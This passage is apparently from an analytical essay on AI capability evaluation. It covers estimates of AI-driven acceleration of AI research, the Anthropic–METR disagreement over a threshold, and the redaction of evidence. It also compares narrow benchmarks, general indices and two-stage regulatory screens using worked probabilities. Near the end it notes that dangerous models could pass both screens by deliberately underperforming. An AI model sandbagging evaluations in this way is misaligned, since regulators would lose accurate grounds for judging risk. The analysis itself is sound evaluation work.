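The company also can't just ask researchers whether they work twice as fast. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that this is a much lower bar than doubling overall progress. More computing power improves models even if researchers find no new methods, so she estimates that methods must improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding new methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power doesn't grow any faster, progress in methods rises with the square root of researchers' output, so output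 has to rise by a factor of about four to nine (2² to 3²). She thinks the current figure may need to be around ten because the easier improvements have already been found. This is a simple model with uncertain inputs, but it shows how staff could report being 12 times as productive while overall progress only doubled.

People who looked at much the same evidence disagreed about the threshold. Anthropic's August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that the threshold had already been crossed. Zinner adds that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the report, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been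 crossed by then. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, concluded in early November that Anthropic had crossed it.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. According to Zinner, the company based this on forecasts for its future models and its overall rate of progress, not on the performance of its existing models. A day earlier, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had said that this model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the filing was about the company's pace rather than a particular model.

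Using expectations makes it possible to anticipate an acceleration, whereas an index shows it only after the faster research has happened. Anthropic admitted in the same filing that it had noticed a past acceleration only after it occurred. However, outsiders can't check the forecasts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, but that most of the reasoning behind this figure is missing from the public version.

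Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help other developers go faster. He also promised a report on where the company stands against its policy. A better metric wouldn't remove the conflict over disclosure, because the details that would let outsiders verify the trend may also help competitors reproduce it.

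### Proposals for combining metrics

Vaintrob prefers to track sets of narrow benchmarks and milestones, such as the first time a model completes a certain kind of attack. Milestones don't need a scale with equal intervals, and when a model reaches one, the assessor knows what the model did. She also suggests splitting a critical capability into fairly independent skills and recording when models acquire each one.

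In the best case, counting the skills models have acquired can give a forecast without anyone knowing which skill is hardest. Suppose a dangerous capability needs ten skills, which arrive at random times spread evenly over some unknown period. On average, the eighth arrives 8/11 of the way through the period and the tenth 10/11. If models acquired the eighth skill after four years, the last should arrive after about five. This forecast depends on the assumption that the times are random. If models lack the last two skills because those are much harder than the others, it could be wrong by many years.

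A set of narrow tests can also raise many more false alarms than a single test. If each test wrongly fails 5% of safe models, and the errors are independent, seven tests will fail about 30% of safe models at least once, the same share as the broad screen fails in the invented example. These false alarms would be easier to investigate, because the regulator would know which test each model had failed and could repeat it. The main weakness is that even a large set of tests will miss a harm that none of them was designed to detect.

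Vaintrob has also asked which is the narrowest set of capabilities that would capture nearly everything relevant to risk. She suggests it might be the skills needed for AI research, or long-term planning combined with technical skill. Nobody has yet shown that such a set exists, but it would be much broader than a Go rating and much narrower than a general index.

A general index works better as an early warning of dangers nobody has specified. Since scores in most subjects rise together, a model with an unusually high index is probably also better at things nobody has tested. The index takes little work to calculate once the benchmark results are available, so it can prompt a regulator to look more closely before anyone has built a test for the danger.

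This works only for harms that come with general ability. The invented example assumed that the broad screen catches 80% of dangerous models overall. Suppose instead that it catches 95% of those that use known routes but only 20% of the rest, because many of the rest are specialised models with modest general scores. It would then catch 65 of the 100 dangerous models, and 5.3% of the models that passed it would be dangerous, compared with 4.8% for the narrow test. The broad screen would then no longer be better even for excluding danger.

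The remaining proposal is to screen all models with a broad metric and then give narrow tests to those that fail. The best argument for this is that fewer models would need the narrow test (350 of the 1,000 in the example), which matters if the test requires a simulated network that takes months to build. The table shows what would happen if every model took both tests, assuming that the tests' errors are independent.

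| Broad screen | Narrow test | Number of models | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | Fail | 59 | 77% |
| Fail | Pass | 291 | 12% |
| Pass | Fail | 43 | 27% |
| Pass | Pass | 607 | 1.4% |

Models that fail both tests are very likely to be dangerous, and models that pass both are safer than a pass on either test alone would suggest. The 291 models that fail the broad screen but pass the narrow test are harder to judge. Each has a 12% chance of being dangerous, slightly higher than the 10% for an untested model, so passing the narrow test doesn't justify treating the first result as a false alarm and approving them.

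If the regulator approved them, the two-stage procedure would let through 54 of the 100 dangerous models, more than either test alone. It would be good at justifying restrictions but bad at excluding danger. The figures would also change if the tests shared a weakness. For instance, dangerous models could pass both by deliberately underperforming, which would make the 1.4% too low.

A more cautious regulator would keep the 291 models under limited access while testers looked for routes to harm that the narrow test doesn't cover. Each incident may reveal a route that testers can add. If new tests raised coverage from 60% to 80% without causing more false alarms, the narrow test would catch 76 dangerous models, and 2.7% of the models that passed it would be dangerous, a smaller share than with the broad screen. Learning from incidents is reasonable when the early ones are small, but it is a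 poor way to discover a route whose first use would be a catastrophe. For those routes, a regulator has little to rely on except broad warnings and the judgement of people who try to imagine them.
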